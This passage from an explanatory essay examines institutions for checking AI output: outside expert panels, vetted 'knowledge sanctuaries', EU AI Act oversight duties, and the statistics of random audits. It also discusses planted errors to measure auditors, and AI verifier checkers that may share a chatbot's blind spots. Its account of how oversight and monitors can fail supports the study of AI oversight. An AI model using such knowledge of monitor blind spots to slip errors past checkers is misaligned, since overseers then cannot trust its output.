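Some of the group's advice would reduce the harm if its verdict is wrong. The group recommends combining two systems based on different kinds of mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both, and designing software so that people can replace a system quickly. It also wants standards bodies to approve more varied systems, even if these are less efficient.

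On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets the standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST is a government agency with permanent staff, so it is much more likely than a new panel to be doing this work in 30 years. But it was judging standards it had chosen itself, which is a good reason to want an outside panel as well.

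Neither kind of body helps the public when the claims are secret. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice results, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were consulting it about what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

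Publishing the details too soon could help attackers, so there is a good case for waiting. Until then, anyone who believes there is no immediate threat is deferring to two companies and a government. Governments could show such results in confidence to a standing panel of outside cryptographers and set a date by which the panel must publish its assessment. The members would need security clearance, which would make it harder to recruit critics of the government.

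### Knowledge sanctuaries

People who check AI claims also need reliable sources to check them against. Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them locally and through an international consortium.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that two medicines are safe together. Health websites repeat the answer, and an editor copies it into a reference work. Testers then check the chatbot against the reference work and mark its answer as right. If the testers used a collection whose editors had checked the original trials, they would catch the mistake.

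But knowledge that people have vetted can still be wrong, as the physicists found when GPT-6 Astra exposed errors in their own solutions. If a sanctuary refused every correction found by AI, it would preserve its editors' mistakes. It also couldn't accept corrections unchecked without defeating its purpose, so its editors would need to be experts who could examine each one themselves.

Collections also go out of date. Suppose one has 20,000 entries on drug combinations, and 3% of them become outdated each year. After ten years without revision, about a quarter would be outdated. At four entries an hour, reviewing the whole collection would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working for a year. This is cheap compared with running the trials described in the entries, but somebody has to pay for it every few years, including when budgets are tight.

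Marchal and colleagues propose no budget for the sanctuaries and no plan for replacing the people who run them. Existing libraries and universities would be fairly good hosts, because many have outlasted several generations of staff and don't get most of their income from AI companies. They could detect a decline in quality by having a second editor recheck a random sample of entries without seeing the first editor's verdict. If the two editors began to disagree more often, something would have gone wrong with the editing or the evidence.

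### What the EU AI Act requires

A law can oblige organisations to pay for human checking even when they see no profit in it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that screen job applicants. Manufacturers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The Act mentions automation bias by name. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

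Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI that is part of a product such as a medical device. The Act may therefore require nothing of the people who oversee the hospital's image reader until 2028.

The Act's AI literacy duty took effect earlier, in February 2025. As adopted, it required organisations that make or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. The European Commission later proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage staff training, which would give employers much less reason to pay for it.

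Even in full force, these duties would do little to preserve skills over decades. The Act doesn't require regular tests without AI, so an endoscopist who was competent when appointed could get steadily worse at finding polyps unaided. It also doesn't require anyone to train a successor. The Act does even less for the patient with the two medicines, because a general-purpose chatbot is usually not a high-risk system. Regulators could strengthen the oversight duty by asking hospitals to show how many planted errors their overseers catch.

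Marchal and colleagues suggest two further rules that would help patients. Public bodies would set maximum acceptable error rates for fields such as medicine, and developers would publicly record important changes to their models. A patient could then find out if a company had replaced the chatbot's model with a cheaper one.

### Random audits

A limit on errors is useful only if somebody measures them. The simplest method is to choose some of a chatbot's answers at random and have pharmacists check them thoroughly.

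If 1% of answers are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all right is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299, so an auditor who never misses a mistake must check 299 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who misses half of all mistakes will catch them in only 0.5% of answers, and must check 598.

The meaning of a clean audit also depends on the auditor's skill. If a perfect auditor finds no mistakes in 299 answers, the error rate is probably below 1%, but if the auditor misses half of all mistakes, the same result means only that the rate is probably below about 2%. For the patient in the earlier example, a $50 review was worth paying for at 2% but not at 1%, so a decline in the auditor's skill could lead the patient to the wrong decision.

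Detecting that a chatbot has become less accurate takes more checks. An auditor who never misjudged an answer would need to check around 900 answers to have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. At $50 per answer, this would cost $45,000, which is more than one patient could be expected to pay but less than five cents each for a million users.

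A simple random sample can also miss the most dangerous mistakes. Suppose 2% of the combinations people ask about are dangerous, and the chatbot calls one in ten of these safe. A sample of 299 answers would include about six dangerous combinations, giving the auditor only about a 47% chance of seeing this mistake even once. A 95% chance would require 29 dangerous combinations, or about 1,450 random checks. Sampling the dangerous combinations separately would take far fewer checks.

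Auditors can measure their skill by having a colleague plant errors in the AI answers they check. If they catch 40 out of 50 planted errors one year and 25 out of 50 a few years later, they have probably got worse. Planted errors also provide practice that auditors wouldn't get from a good chatbot's rare mistakes. Trainees could check the same answers as experienced auditors and find out immediately which planted errors they missed.

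This makes audits one of the few institutions that could train successors as part of their ordinary work. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the same people keep inventing them. Auditors also need a sample of real questions, which the developer holds and which may contain private medical details. If the developer picks the sample, the results may be too favourable. A regulator could require developers to give auditors access and charge them all a fee to fund the audits, so that no company chose or employed its own auditor.

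### How they compare

| Institution | Who pays | Independent of AI companies? | Where successors come from | Would it notice its own decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams without AI | Hospitals, schools or candidates | Yes, unless the tool's maker runs the test | Every trainee takes part | Yes, if the difficulty stays constant |
| Expert panels | Partly AI companies, in mathematics | Partly, since companies choose whom to approach | Recruitment as needed | Only if someone sends it flawed claims |
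| Knowledge sanctuaries | Nobody yet | Yes, if libraries and universities run them | No plan yet | Yes, if second editors re-examine entries |
| Oversight under the EU AI Act | Organisations that make or use AI | Partly, since they appoint their own overseers | Not covered | Not without further tests |
| Random audits | Possibly a fee on developers | Yes, if auditors choose the sample | Trainees can learn on the job | Yes, with planted errors |

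Exams and audits look best because people can compare their scores from year to year. But they work only where somebody already knows the right answers, so they can't replace panels for checking new theorems or new attacks on cryptography. Auditors of medical answers would also need something like a sanctuary to settle their harder cases.

### Whether oversight becomes a formality

Critics can object that people in these institutions will sign off on AI claims without checking them. A doctor who has to approve 200 AI recommendations a day may soon approve them without reading them, and the hospital can still say that a human was in charge. The experiments on automation bias suggest that this is quite likely.

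Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, doctors who wrote a commentary on AI in medicine, argue that a clinician's lasting role is to answer for decisions made under uncertainty. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (Barney, 2026) quotes them as saying that this responsibility is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. By this standard, a doctor who simply approves whatever an AI recommends is not overseeing it.

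Parsons and Rodman are thinking mainly of treatment choices, which often have no single correct answer because patients differ in the risks they want to take. A doctor can contribute a great deal to such a choice without finding any mistake in the AI's diagnosis. Hospitals that also want oversight to catch mistakes will have to measure whether it does.

Hospitals can start checking their oversight of AI with the records they already have. If testing shows that an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, but a doctor overrules it in 0.1%, that doctor is catching at most 2% of its mistakes. A higher overrule rate wouldn't prove that the oversight was good, because the doctor could be overruling correct advice. Planting errors would show how many the doctor catches, as long as the hospital removed them before they could affect a patient. If a hospital finds that its overseers catch almost nothing, it should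 give them fewer cases and more time, or admit that the AI is making the decisions.

### Whether AI checkers are a better use of the money

The other objection is that AI can do the checking more cheaply. Marchal and colleagues themselves suggest that when two AI agents disagree, a third "verifier" agent could examine their records, decide between them, and leave its own record for people to inspect.

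For finding errors, the cost comparison favours AI overwhelmingly. Suppose an AI checker charges 10 cents an answer and catches 60% of mistakes, while a pharmacist charges $50 and catches 80%. If 1% of answers are wrong, $15,000 would buy:

| Checker | Answers checked | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 150,000 | about 900 |
| Pharmacists | 300 | 2 or 3 |

A society that wanted to catch as many mistakes as possible would spend most of the money on the AI checker. But it could calculate this only if it knew the checker's catch rate, which could be far below 60% if the checker shared the chatbot's blind spots.

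People would therefore still need to check some of the answers that the AI checker had passed. About 0.4% of those answers would be wrong, so pharmacists who catch 80% of mistakes would have to check about 930 answers, at a cost of around $46,000, for a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the chatbot answered ten million questions a year, the AI checker would cost $1 million, and the human audit would add less than 5% to that.

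As the AI checker improved, the pharmacists would have to read more answers to find anything it had missed. Testing the checker with planted errors would be quicker, since 100 would be enough to estimate its catch rate to within about ten percentage points. But the planted errors would have to resemble the mistakes that a good chatbot would make about real medicines. An AI could suggest some, though it might not think of the ones that AI checkers tend to miss. Writing those would take people who know a good deal of pharmacology.
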